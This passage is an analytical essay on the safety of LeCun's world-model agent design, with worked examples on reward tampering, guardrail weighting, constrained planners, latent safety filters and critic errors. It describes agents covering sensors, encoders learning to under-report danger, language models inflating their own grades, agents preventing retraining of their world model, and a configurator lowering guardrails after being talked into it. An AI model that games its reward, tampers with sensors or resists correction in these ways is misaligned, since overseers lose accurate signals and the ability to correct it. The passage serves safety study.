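Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't stop an agent from covering a smoke detector, because the current formula would still receive a false reading. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's beliefs. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. A reward based on the latest image is highest when the lens is covered with these pictures. But the pictures later come off, so a model trained to predict future images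 does better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are. A reward based on that information can encourage the agent to do the real task instead of covering the lens.

This works only under conditions much like the smoke detector's. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the task only if some possible future observation would reveal the task. The reward function also has to decode the beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that are decoded wrongly. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model encodes 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed formula would encourage opposite behaviour in the two cases, as in the rotated knife example. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent further training of its own model, which would be a problem for engineers who want the encoder to keep learning.

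They also show that a reward function with access to everything the agent has seen and done can in principle always avoid the problem, if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. The proof is almost trivial, since the function simply rewards the one correct sequence of actions. A more modest version is practical. If the reward function penalizes covering a detector by more than 2, the robot in the example puts out the fire. The designers would then have to think of the other ways to quiet a detector, such as opening the window beside it.

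### When training does the tampering

The incentives above concern what an agent chooses to do, but an encoder can also come to represent situations as less dangerous than they are without any choice being made. LeCun writes that the gradient of the cost can flow back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". The gradient measures how a small change in each number inside these modules would change the cost.

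Computing a cost from learned perceptions is harmless during planning, because the software holds the encoder and the world model fixed and adjusts only the actions. During learning, whether it is harmless depends on what the software adjusts. Suppose the robot has recorded a frame with a knife near someone's arm, and training is set up to lower that frame's cost. Training can't change where the knife was, so it can lower the cost only by changing how the encoder represents the knife.

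A one-number encoder is enough to see this. Let s = wx, where x = 1 for the dangerous frame and w = 0.9, and keep the rule from the rotated knife example:

IC(s) = 10 × max(0, s − 0.5)

The cost is 4, and its slope with respect to w is 10. With a step size of 0.01, each update lowers w by 0.1. After four updates, w is 0.5 and the cost is 0, but the updates haven't changed the formula or reduced the danger to anyone's arm.

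A real encoder is also trained on other objectives, which may limit how far it shifts. If a second loss of 50(w − 0.9)² ties the encoder to a measured value, training settles at w = 0.8, where the gradients of the two losses cancel. The rule then gives 3 instead of 4. This is much better than 0, but the error is always an underestimate, which is the dangerous direction.

A JEPA's own loss might offer less resistance, because it can stay the same when the latent space rotates. No rotation can lower the average cost over all the data if the vectors have exactly the round Gaussian distribution that LeJEPA aims for, but real data won't fit that distribution exactly. Engineers might also apply the cost gradient only to the robot's recent experience, and a rotation could then make those frames look safe while making others look dangerous.

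The danger therefore arises only if training changes the encoder's weights to lower the cost of recorded scenes. LeCun's sentence allows this but doesn't require it, and his main method for training the encoder is prediction. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an encoder learns to under-report in this way.

The software can prevent this by treating the encoder's output as a constant when it calculates training signals from the intrinsic cost, a technique called stopping the gradient. In the example, w stays at 0.9 and the cost at 4. The planner can still use the cost's slope to improve its actions. The software must also stop the gradient from reaching the world model's weights, or training could teach the model to predict low-cost futures, although comparison with what really happens would tend to correct that. The same applies to the later intrinsic cost that serves as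 the critic's training target, since an encoder could make that target very easy to predict by giving every scene the same cost.

Stopping the gradient also prevents the encoder from learning which details matter to the cost. Engineers can supply that information by tying coordinates to measured quantities, as they might to prevent rotations. This is safer than letting the gradient through because under-reporting then increases the training error.

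### What trained agents have done

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested how small simulated agents behave when they can satisfy a drive directly. Each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. The agent's discomfort is the sum of the squares of its needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and it earns reward whenever its discomfort falls. In some runs it also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing the button tampers with an input, since it changes the numbers used in the reward formula but not the formula itself.

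In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It learned to do this in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

The reward did not favour this behaviour. An agent can't gain more relief in an episode than the 0.75 of discomfort it starts with, however often it presses the button. In the settings with a button, Metoyer found a way to finish the task that earned at least 1.46 on every layout he checked. On a smaller grid, he also calculated the best possible policy exactly. It pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps.

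The trained agents instead kept behaving almost at random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes, while their needs stayed low. They did not all use the button excessively, either. A random agent would use it on 14% of steps, and the typical share in Metoyer's four settings ranged from 6% to 27%. He concludes that the agents failed to learn the task, which is a safer claim than that they learned to tamper.

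In one setting, penalizing each press led more runs to solve the task. Of 20 runs, 1 solved it with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. At 0.1, only 7 runs still pressed at least once per episode, and at 1, none did. Agents with no drives solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, so agents did worse with drives they could satisfy without penalty than with no drives.

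Drives selected because they help agents learn can still fail when a shortcut is available. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used two search programs to try 240 combinations of drives and selected one that helped agents learn. When new agents were trained with this combination and a free reset button, their average success rate across training fell from 83% to 14%. The search had never included the button, so it did not select for drives that could withstand it.

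These agents learned by trial and error and had no world model for planning. LeCun's planner would presumably come closer to the exact solution on the small grid, tampering briefly and then doing its task. But his cost gives a stronger incentive to tamper because it adds up the level of discomfort at every step, whereas Metoyer rewards a fall in discomfort, which limits the total. If three needs stay at 0.5 for 100 steps, LeCun's sum is 75, and a free reset could remove nearly all of it.

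*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves that if tampering always gives the maximum reward of 1, and no honest action can average more than some r below 1, then every honest step loses at least 1 − r in expected reward compared with tampering. According to Metoyer, language models in the same study inflated their grades when those grades set their own reward. He also describes Osei's experiment, in which a trained network exploited a cheap sensor for almost the maximum reward and never achieved the real objective. The theorem doesn't apply to Metoyer's own agents because their relief is capped, but they failed anyway. An analysis of incentives can therefore miss failures that come from the learning process.

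### Agents that have never tampered

One objection to much of this theory is that a trained agent doesn't necessarily want a low cost reading as such. It has learned to value the things that went with low costs in its experience, such as fires going out. If it has never covered a smoke detector, it hasn't learned to value doing so, and it may regard a covered detector much as a person regards an addictive drug they have never tried.

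Metoyer's two studies don't refute this claim, because his agents had the button from the start of training. Nor do Ring and Orseau, who assume an agent that is already confident about the box. The claim also suggests keeping detectors out of the robot's reach while it learns, as a practical precaution.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a more capable AI, even one that had no chance to tamper during training, might later work out the mechanism that delivered its rewards. It could then reinterpret its past rewards as coming from that mechanism and decide that it wants to control it. This is possible, but an agent can understand where its rewards came from without caring about the source. Whether it comes to care depends largely on how closely its learned values fit the reward.

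In LeCun's agent, the reply is most convincing for the critic and the fast policy, which both learn from experience. A curiosity drive weakens it somewhat, because a robot that looks for actions with uncertain results may well try covering things. The reply hardly applies to the planner, which computes the intrinsic cost of states the robot has never visited. If the fire term depends on the detector's reading, and the world model has learned from tea towels and table lamps how a cloth affects what it covers, the planner can compute a total cost of 1 for covering the detector the first time it evaluates that action.

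## Guardrail terms and the weights that set their force

Even if nobody tampers with a guardrail and it measures the right variable, whether it stops a harmful plan depends on how the planner combines it with the agent's other objectives. Designers can add the guardrail to those objectives as a penalty, or impose it as a constraint that rules out any plan that breaks it.

Suppose a child is sitting in the way as the household robot brings a pan of hot soup to the table. Passing the pan over the child's head incurs a guardrail penalty of 10 but lowers the robot's other costs by 12, because dinner arrives hot and on time. Waiting for the child to move incurs no penalty but lowers the other costs by only 1. If the robot adds these terms together, the first plan has a net gain of 2 and the second a net gain of 1, so it passes the pan over the child. If the guardrail is a constraint instead, the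 planner discards the first plan before comparing gains, even if that plan would lower the other costs by 12,000.

Doubling the penalty's weight fixes this case, since 12 − 20 is −8, but not the next one, where the gain is 25. An enormous weight causes a different problem, because the estimated chance of an accident is almost never exactly zero. If the penalty is a million times that chance, a risk of one in 100,000 adds a penalty of 10, and the robot would stay in its dock unless an errand was worth more than 10.

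A constraint has to tolerate small risks for the same reason, so it needs a limit, such as a 1% chance of burning someone. The planner compares this limit with the world model's estimate, so a plan with an estimated risk of 0.8% passes even if the true risk is 5%. Over a thousand such plans, the model predicts 8 burns and about 50 happen. A penalty based on the same estimate would be too small by the same factor. The errors probably won't average out, because a search through many plans tends to favour those whose risk the model underestimates.

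### A weighted sum that LeCun describes as a constraint

The guardrails in LeCun's 2022 equations are penalties because they are terms in a weighted sum. His later statements make them sound more like constraints. In the slides for his 2024 Harvard lecture, LeCun defines guardrails as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety", although he still describes the agent as finding the actions that minimise its objectives. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) said that such a system "has to obey and optimize the guardrail objective" with every output. He added that nobody can jailbreak it, whereas there is always a way around a language model's fine-tuning.

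"Obey" and "optimize" describe different designs. An agent that minimises a weighted sum considers every term but doesn't have to obey any of them. The Harvard slides compare designing objectives for AI to making laws, which include both penalties that can be weighed against other goals and rules that must be obeyed. A delivery firm can treat parking fines as a cost of doing business, but it can't legally keep driving after losing its licence.

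LeCun may not see much difference between a constraint and a cost, since his 2022 paper treats constraint satisfaction and energy minimisation as the same kind of reasoning. Mathematically, a constraint is a cost term that is zero when a plan complies and infinite when it doesn't. But that term is flat except for one jump, so it gives the planner no slope to follow, and LeCun wants every module to be differentiable. A steep, finite penalty provides a slope, but some gain could outweigh it. Planners that sample whole plans and compare them, like those in the robot-arm experiments, don't need a slope and can apply a hard limit directly.

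### What would keep the configurator from lowering a guardrail

Even if a guardrail term is fixed, changing its weight changes how strongly it constrains the system. In the 2022 paper, LeCun recognises part of this danger. He suggests that the configurator should adjust nothing about the intrinsic terms except their weights, because more complex changes could make the basic drives "difficult to control, including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". The critic's terms can be more flexible. Limiting the configurator to weights is a sensible precaution, but it can still switch a guardrail off by setting its weight to zero.

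There are good reasons to let the weight vary. If it were always high, the robot could not hand a cook the bread knife they asked for, because doing so brings a blade close to a person. The configurator therefore needs to distinguish this situation from one in which someone happens to be standing in the way.

LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, points out that the paper also doesn't specify how the configurator learns to adjust guardrail terms. According to the post, the configurator is especially critical because people can change the agent's motivations only by adjusting the cost.

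The most obvious method, training the configurator to lower the agent's total cost as the planner does, would fail. A guardrail contributes u × IC to that total, so the slope with respect to u is IC. For a scene with IC = 4 and a step size of 0.05, each update lowers u by 0.2. A weight of 1 reaches zero after five updates and then turns negative, after which the robot scores better the closer the blade comes to someone.

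Engineers would presumably notice that, so suppose they reward the configurator for results instead. With a high guardrail weight, the robot completes 950 of 1,000 errands and injures nobody. With a low weight, it takes more shortcuts, completes 990 errands and injures one person. If an errand counts for 1 and an injury for −20, the scores are 950 and 970, and the configurator learns the low weight. The designers can make an injury count for more than 40 errands, but then they have again set an exchange rate between injuries and errands. Even then, if the low weight carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury per errand, there is a 37% chance that no injury occurs during the 1,000 training errands and the low weight appears harmless.

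Preventing the configurator from changing the guardrail weights isn't enough, because the robot's choice of plan depends only on the ratio between weights. If a plan has a fixed guardrail penalty of 10 and a task gain of 8, the robot rejects it. But if the configurator doubles the weight of the task term, the gain becomes 16 and the robot accepts the plan. A minimum guardrail weight therefore has to come with an upper limit on every other term, including the critic's learned terms.

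The configurator also weakens LeCun's claim about jailbreaking. It takes input from all the other modules, so what the robot sees and hears can affect the weights. If someone tells the robot that the knife is a rubber prop for a school play, the configurator may lower the guardrail's weight even though the guardrail's formula hasn't changed. The claim would be more convincing for an agent whose guardrails were constraints that nothing in the agent could relax.

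### Budgets for the average and limits for each run

Reinforcement learning has a standard way of stating limits without an exchange rate, the constrained Markov decision process. The agent receives a reward for its task and a separate cost for hazards. It looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget b:

maximise J^R(π) subject to J^C(π) ≤ b

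J^R and J^C are averages over all the runs the policy might produce. Suppose 99 deliveries out of 100 have a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 100. The average is 1, so the policy satisfies a budget of 1. That is acceptable if the cost measures tyre wear, but not if it measures burns. A limit of 5 on each run would rule out the bad delivery, but it would allow a policy with a cost of 2 on every run, which exceeds the budget of 1 for the average. People usually want a limit on each run when a single accident matters.

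*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that follow spoken or written instructions, counts a run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any collision cost. In LeCun's design, as his Harvard slides describe it, a planner can consider several possible futures and plan either for the average or for the worst.

The closest published relative of a guardrail in LeCun's design may be SafeDreamer, a planning agent whose developers cite his 2022 paper. As Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, describe it, one version searches for plans much as the robot-arm planner does, by repeatedly sampling around the average of the best ones, but adds a safety check to each round:

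1. A trained cost model predicts the cost of each sampled plan. Some of the plans come from a policy trained only for reward.
2. The agent scales the predicted cost up to the length of a whole episode and compares it with b. A 15-step plan with a predicted cost of 0.03 gets a score of 2 if an episode lasts 1,000 steps.
3. If enough plans pass, the agent discards the others and ranks the rest by reward. If too few pass, it ignores reward and ranks all the plans by cost, lowest first.

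The check works as a constraint, because a plan that fails it is rejected whatever its reward, as long as enough other plans pass. Scaling up the cost of the next few steps to the whole episode also avoids relying on the cost critic, whose errors Huang and colleagues wanted to keep out of the check. But it assumes that the rest of the episode will be about as dangerous as those steps. A robot that spends them putting a knife in a low drawer gets a good score, even if the knife hurts someone later in the episode.

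Two other details weaken the guarantee. When too few plans pass, the agent still acts, and even the lowest-cost plan may be over the limit. Some fallback is unavoidable because standing still is also an action, and it can be dangerous, as when a car is approaching. The agent also draws its action from around an average of good plans, which may not be a good plan. If one route passes a child on the left and another passes on the right, their average can run straight into the child. Repeated rounds of search will usually settle on one side, but the agent doesn't check the final action against the limit.

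SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on various simulated tasks with hazards in Safety-Gymnasium, including some where the agent had only camera images. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier methods with a cost limit close to zero often exceeded it, or stayed within it but couldn't do the task. So a constraint on predicted costs can work well when the world model has learned from the kind of situation it has to predict. As with the planning experiments, though, we can infer little about social guardrails from this result, because no simulator can supply the correct cost of ignoring someone's distress as training data for the cost model.

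### Letting measured harm set the price

Many constrained agents turn the budget back into a penalty and let its weight change during training. This is the Lagrangian method, and some versions of SafeDreamer use it too:

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J^R(π) − λ(J^C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. When the cost exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so minimising over λ raises it. When the cost is below the budget, λ falls. SafeDreamer's planning version adjusts λ using the costs the agent encounters in an episode, not the costs its model predicts.

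Adjusting a guardrail's weight according to measured harm is a better template for training a configurator than lowering the total cost, because the weight moves against the agent's interest. If a robot keeps bringing blades too close to people, the guardrail's weight rises. But somebody has to measure the harm first, and the weight rises only after the harm has happened. A long safe period also lowers the weight again if the harm budget is positive. With a budget of zero, the weight never falls, which may explain why some agents trained this way stop completing their tasks.

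A learned multiplier can also work worse than a fixed weight. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested groups of agents that learn mostly from a world model's predictions. Agents that gave predicted cost the same weight as reward incurred less than half the cost of agents that ignored it. In a simulated control task with a tight cost limit, agents with this fixed weight stayed within the limit, while agents with a learned multiplier exceeded it. The predictions were therefore probably good enough, and the problem was probably how the multiplier was set. The comparison used only one task per benchmark, so it doesn't establish that fixed weights are better in general, but it suggests that engineers should test the configurator separately from the guardrails it controls.

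### The fast policy acts without the cost

None of these arrangements helps when the agent acts without planning. LeCun's fast mode, Mode-1, uses a policy A that the agent has trained to copy its own plans. For each state s[t] in a finished plan, training adjusts A to reduce

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where ǎ[t] is the planned action and D measures how much the two actions differ.

The difference between two actions is a poor measure of danger. Suppose the planned path keeps the knife 10 centimetres from someone's arm. An error of 12 centimetres adds the same amount to D whether it moves the blade further away or into the arm. Rare situations also have little influence on D. If nobody was in the way in 990 of 1,000 planned trips to the knife block, a policy that always goes straight matches the plan 99% of the time. So even if the planner treats the guardrail as a hard constraint, the policy is trained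 only on examples in which the constraint held.

At ETH Zurich, LeCun said that an action as familiar as standing up from a chair "could be just a policy". But he had said in the same talk that the system obeys its guardrails with every output, which can't be literally true if it produces some outputs without computing the guardrails. Familiarity also isn't a reliable sign of safety, because a robot may have carried a knife across the kitchen a thousand times before the family's toddler learns to walk.

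Huang and colleagues also wanted a fast policy and found a better compromise. One version of SafeDreamer trains it on 15-step sequences imagined by the world model. The policy learns directly to raise the predicted reward and lower the predicted cost, so a mistake that leads to harm counts for more in training than a harmless one. But it no longer uses the predicted cost when it acts. Wang and colleagues note that such policies can keep the biases of the imagined experience they learned from.

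The 2022 design contains most of what a last-moment check would need. In Mode-1, the agent can optionally predict the next state and its cost, but LeCun uses this prediction to correct the world model after the action, not to stop the action. Engineers could easily add a veto, but a check that looks only one step ahead will often come too late. For example, it may not predict a collision until a car is 5 metres from a wall, when the car needs 8 metres to stop.

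### Safety filters in a learned latent space

A safety filter solves this problem by checking whether the robot could still avoid failure after the proposed action. If so, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes one from a separate policy designed only for safety. The filter doesn't depend on how the robot chose the action, so it works for both the planner and the fast policy.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes such a filter inside a world model. A trained classifier gives each latent state z a margin l(z), which is negative if the state counts as a failure. The filter then needs the safety value V(z), the lowest margin the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as it can:

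V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the state after action a. For the car that can't stop in time, l is still positive but V is already negative. An exact solution is out of reach for latent vectors with hundreds of numbers (544 in one of the experiments), so reinforcement learning approximates V from imagined sequences.

Taking the minimum of the margins along a plan, instead of their sum, removes the problem of weights. If the margins are 3, 2, −1 and 4, their sum is 8 but their minimum is −1, so no number of safe moments can offset the dangerous one.

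In control theory, filters of this kind come with safety proofs, which are probably the closest engineers have to safety "by construction." The proofs typically assume known equations of motion and a correctly specified set of failures. A latent filter has to learn both, so the proofs no longer cover the real robot, but the filter is useful for failures that nobody can write as a formula, such as spilling a drink or toppling a stack of blocks.

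Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated the consequences with a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 runs, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The model kept predicting the old speed, so three earlier kinds of latent filter intervened too late and the car hit an obstacle. One of them, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a state as unsafe when several predictors disagree about it. This is a reasonable defence when training included no examples of a failure, but here the predictors agreed and were all wrong.

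Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. It draws a region around the next predicted state, larger after large errors, and uses the lowest safety value inside it. As the errors grew on the slippery patch, the filter became more cautious and the car steered away in time. The filter reduced failures in simulation and on hardware, and the robots still completed their tasks.

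Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the size of the region, not how often the robot crashes. The bound is loose early in a run. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, the formula allows an extra 19 percentage points over 100 steps and about 2 over 1,000. The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the runs used for calibration, which may not hold on an unexpectedly slippery floor.

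A more basic limitation is that the filter compares the prediction with the encoder's output. If the encoder misses the person kneeling behind the table and the world model predicts an empty space, the two agree, the error is close to zero, and the filter does not intervene when it should. Wang and colleagues warn that components sharing representations and data can fail together, so a filter would be a better safeguard if it used a different sensor and a separately trained encoder.

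Newer filters are also becoming adjustable. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify at run time what to avoid. It measures how similar a state is to a given failure in latent space, and a calibrated threshold determines how much similarity counts as failure. This could solve the problem of the cook who wants to be handed the knife. But whoever chooses the threshold has the configurator's power over the guardrail, and can make the failure set so small that the filter offers as little protection as a penalty with a tiny weight.

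### Narrow physical rules

Guardrails are most likely to work when they limit something a sensor can measure and act outside the weighted sum. An upper limit on arm speed, like a force limit, can sit in the motor controller, where it has no weight for the configurator to lower and also applies in the fast mode. The rule is simple but helps a lot, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. A 4-kilogram arm carries 8 joules at 2 metres per second and an eighth of a joule at a quarter of a metre per second.

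LeCun's rule against swinging an arm near people is harder to implement, because recognising people takes a trained network. Designers can avoid the need for recognition by limiting the arm's speed all the time, but this makes the robot slow. They can also limit the speed unless the network gives a high probability that nobody is nearby, which slows the robot less but depends on that probability being accurate.

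Automatic emergency braking shows that a narrow rule can achieve a lot even when it relies on a learned detector. A simple version divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed. At 12 metres and 10 metres per second, the car has 1.2 seconds left, and it brakes even if the driver is in a hurry. LeCun says in LeCun and Manyika that these systems, which use neural networks to recognise what is ahead, became mandatory in Europe and led to 40% fewer frontal collisions. This strongly supports his view that engineers can build useful guardrails without solving every problem first. But the braking system backs up a human driver, whereas an autonomous robot that misses an obstacle may have nobody else to react.

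Such rules also depend on the harm being immediate and physical. Speed, force, distance and temperature cover many of the ways a robot can hurt someone directly, but they capture little of obedience, empathy or harm that comes later. For example, a robot can carry a bread knife slowly, gently and well away from everyone, then leave it in a drawer that a toddler can open.

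## How the critic is trained and where its errors come from

If a robot leaves a bread knife in a drawer and a toddler finds it ten minutes later, only the critic could have given that plan a high cost. The agent learns the critic's forecasts from experience, so they can be wrong even if every hardwired rule is right.

### How much of a plan's score the critic supplies

In principle, the agent could do without a critic by running its world model further ahead. At ten predictions per simulated second, simulating ten minutes takes 6,000 predictions, so a planner comparing 500 plans would need three million before moving. A model that predicts in longer, more abstract steps would need fewer, but LeCun notes that abstraction eliminates a lot of detail. That detail could easily include the height of a drawer.

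Suppose that every future step costs 1 and that each step counts 1% less than the one before (γ = 0.99). The whole future then costs 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A plan of H steps covers

(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

of this, and the critic has to supply the rest.

| Steps in the plan | From the intrinsic cost | From the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 95.1 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 60.5 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 13.4 |

For the five-step plan, a 10% error in the critic's forecast is about 9.5, nearly twice what the intrinsic cost contributes.

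The table assumes that the planner adds the critic's forecast once, at the end of the plan, but LeCun's formula adds it at every predicted state. If the critic forecasts the discounted sum of all later costs, each state in this example has an intrinsic cost of 1 and a forecast of 99, so forecasts make up 99% of the total cost however long the plan is. The configurator's weights could reduce that share.

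The critic can contribute a large share of a plan's total cost without affecting which plan is chosen. If it adds 95 to every candidate, the intrinsic cost still determines the choice. The critic's errors matter when they differ between plans, as they would if it underestimated the danger of the drawer but not of the knife block.

Planning further ahead gives only limited protection against the critic's errors. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on how far a planner that relies on a learned critic can fall short of the best possible behaviour. Compared with an agent that takes the action with the critic's best forecast, planning H steps ahead multiplies the influence of the critic's error by at most γᴴ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this guarantees a reduction of only 4% for five steps and 39% for fifty. The bound also includes errors in the world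 model, whose effect can grow as the plan gets longer.

### Fitting the critic to memory

LeCun's training procedure is short. Whenever the intrinsic cost module scores a state during planning, it stores the time τ, the state s[τ] and the intrinsic cost IC(s[τ]) in memory. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost from a time δ later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

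‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

Suppose the robot leaves the knife in the drawer at 6:00 and the toddler is holding it at 6:10, a state with an intrinsic cost of 7. If the critic is trained to forecast the intrinsic cost ten minutes ahead, its forecast at 6:00 should have been 7. If it forecast 1, the squared error is 36, and training moves the forecast towards 7.

But if the toddler takes the knife at 6:04 and a parent takes it away at 6:05, the intrinsic cost at 6:10 is 0, and the critic learns to rate the drawer as harmless. A critic that predicts the cost at only one delay misses any cost that occurs before or after it, so LeCun also allows the critic to predict a discounted sum of later costs.

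Squared error also makes the best forecast an average. If the toddler finds the knife on one evening in ten, at a cost of 70, the critic should forecast 7, just as it would if a cost of 7 were certain. LeCun mentions that a critic could instead predict the whole distribution of later costs. That seems worth the extra effort for a guardrail, since designers may want the robot to avoid a small chance of serious injury more strongly than a minor nuisance that is sure to happen.

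### Using the critic's own forecasts as targets

To add up all later costs, the agent has to wait until they have happened. Reinforcement learning usually avoids the wait with temporal-difference learning, which trains the forecast for one state towards the next state's cost plus the critic's own forecast from there:

IC(s[t+1]) + γTC(s[t+1])

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this use of learned estimates as targets "bootstrapping". It lets the agent learn from incomplete experience and can also make the targets less noisy. One reason, according to *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026), is that bootstrapping effectively pools information from many different states. If the robot can reach the drawer by twenty routes, the estimates for all twenty can use the same forecast for "knife in drawer", which is learned from every evening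 the knife was there.

The disadvantage is that the critic also learns the errors in its own forecasts. Suppose a state is 100 steps from the end of a task, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and every forecast is 0.1 below its target. The last forecast is 0.1 too low, the one before it is 0.2 too low, and the first is 10 too low. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the error in a forecast is exactly the sum of the gaps between forecasts and targets from that step onward. If the gaps were equally large but random in sign, they would typically add up to only about 1. The average squared training error is 0.01 in both cases, so engineers can't tell from a small training error whether the forecasts are accurate.

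Adding up several recorded costs before using a forecast can shorten the chain of forecasts. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the factor by which errors can accumulate as 1/(1 − γ) when the critic bootstraps after every step and 1/(1 − γʰ) when it bootstraps every h steps. With γ = 0.99, ten-step targets reduce this factor from 100 to about 10.5. However, the recorded costs depend on what the agent did at the time, which may differ from what it would do now. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* includes a separate error term for this difference. The term is zero for one-step targets and grows as the targets get longer.

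In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Their "combination lock" task has 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, an agent must choose the correct one of two actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. They trained one critic with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets. Both matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step critic's forecasts were much less accurate, especially in states far from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

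Park and colleagues also trained agents on four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and success often levelled off far below 100%. Multi-step targets improved results on many tasks with the same data, but still no method solved all four. They had removed camera images and unfamiliar goals from the tasks, so poor perception and missing data are unlikely to explain the failures.

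These agents had no world model, so the results don't transfer directly to LeCun's design. His simplest loss doesn't use bootstrapping, because its target is a recorded intrinsic cost. But he also compares his procedure to A2C, a reinforcement learning method that does, and a critic that forecasts hours ahead would probably need to bootstrap too. Using the world model to lengthen the targets may not help much. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which longer simulated targets brought diminishing gains even with a perfect simulator.

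### Errors that new experience can correct

The critic's forecasts can become wrong when the agent's behaviour changes, because the costs that follow a state depend on what the agent does next. Suppose the configurator has always given the blade guardrail a high weight, so the robot has never hurt anyone while holding a knife. The critic learns that holding a knife leads to almost no later cost. If the configurator then lowers the weight, the robot starts passing closer to people, but the critic still forecasts almost no cost.

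In many planners this mismatch is permanent, because the critic forecasts the results of following a fast policy that only suggests actions to the planner. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, divide the critic's error into two parts:

V − V^π = (V − V^p) + (V^p − V^π)

V is the critic's estimate, V^p the true value of following the fast policy p, and V^π the true value of following the planner π. The critic's error relative to the planner, V − V^π, is the sum of V − V^p and V^p − V^π. Better fitting reduces the first term but not the second. Reducing the second requires a policy that resembles the planner, which is difficult if the planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right while the policy can only represent variations around one route.

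Ye and Elsheikh used a more flexible policy that can represent both. On a simulated humanoid running task, the critic's error fell from 51% early in training to below 7%, while two earlier methods had errors between 29% and 82%. They attribute some of the remaining error to stored plans that lag behind the current planner. New data corrects this kind of error, but some of it returns each time the behaviour changes.

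**Memories from an earlier encoder.** The memory in LeCun's architecture stores states as latent vectors. In the earlier example of a rotated latent space, the encoder mapped a knife near someone's arm to (0.9, 0.1) before its update and an empty worktop to the same vector afterwards. A critic that trains on the old memories will learn to predict injuries from an empty worktop. The problem shrinks as new memories outnumber the old ones, but engineers can fix it faster by keeping the camera recordings and re-encoding them with the updated encoder. Imagined states have no recordings, so the agent would have to discard them or imagine them again.

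The critic may misjudge states the agent has never visited. Byrnes asks how it will generalize from past observations of intrinsic cost to plans unlike anything it has experienced, such as those of an AI that can invent new technology. Smaller gaps in experience already cause errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that when the planning agent TD-MPC2 learned without its planner, its critic gave nearly the same forecast for every episode and greatly underestimated the rewards, apparently because it had never seen actions that led to high ones.

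Visiting such states would correct the forecasts, but an agent with a good planner may never visit them. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a world of six states, including two end points, one of which the critic overestimates. When the agent starts on the left, its planner always finds the other end point, which has a reward of 10, so the agent never discovers the error. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse end point. An agent that only followed the critic would have gone straight to the overestimated end point and corrected the forecast.

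Lin and colleagues consider this mismatch between the planner and the policy the main reason TD-MPC2, trained with its planner, overestimates rewards. The error was 15% for a simple simulated hopper, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% for two humanoid tasks. For LeCun's agent, overestimating reward means underestimating cost, which is the dangerous direction. To correct the error by experience, the robot would also have to put the knife in the drawer and observe the result.

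### Errors that more of the same data leaves in place

**Features that went together in training.** Suppose that leaving a hot pan within a child's reach leads to a later cost of 4, and that every hot pan in the training data was steaming. Let h be 1 if the pan is hot and m be 1 if it is steaming. The critic learns the forecast

TC = ah + bm

Any a and b that add up to 4 fit the data perfectly. For a hot pan that is dry and so not steaming, the forecast equals a, which could be 4, 2 or 0. Training on a few dry pans would determine a, but training on any number of additional steaming pans would not. Some reinforcement learning agents have learned to pursue the wrong goal because of similar coincidences in training.

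Engineers can easily collect the missing examples once they think of dry pans. But they can't do this for every pair of features in a kitchen, and the features in a latent vector aren't labeled.

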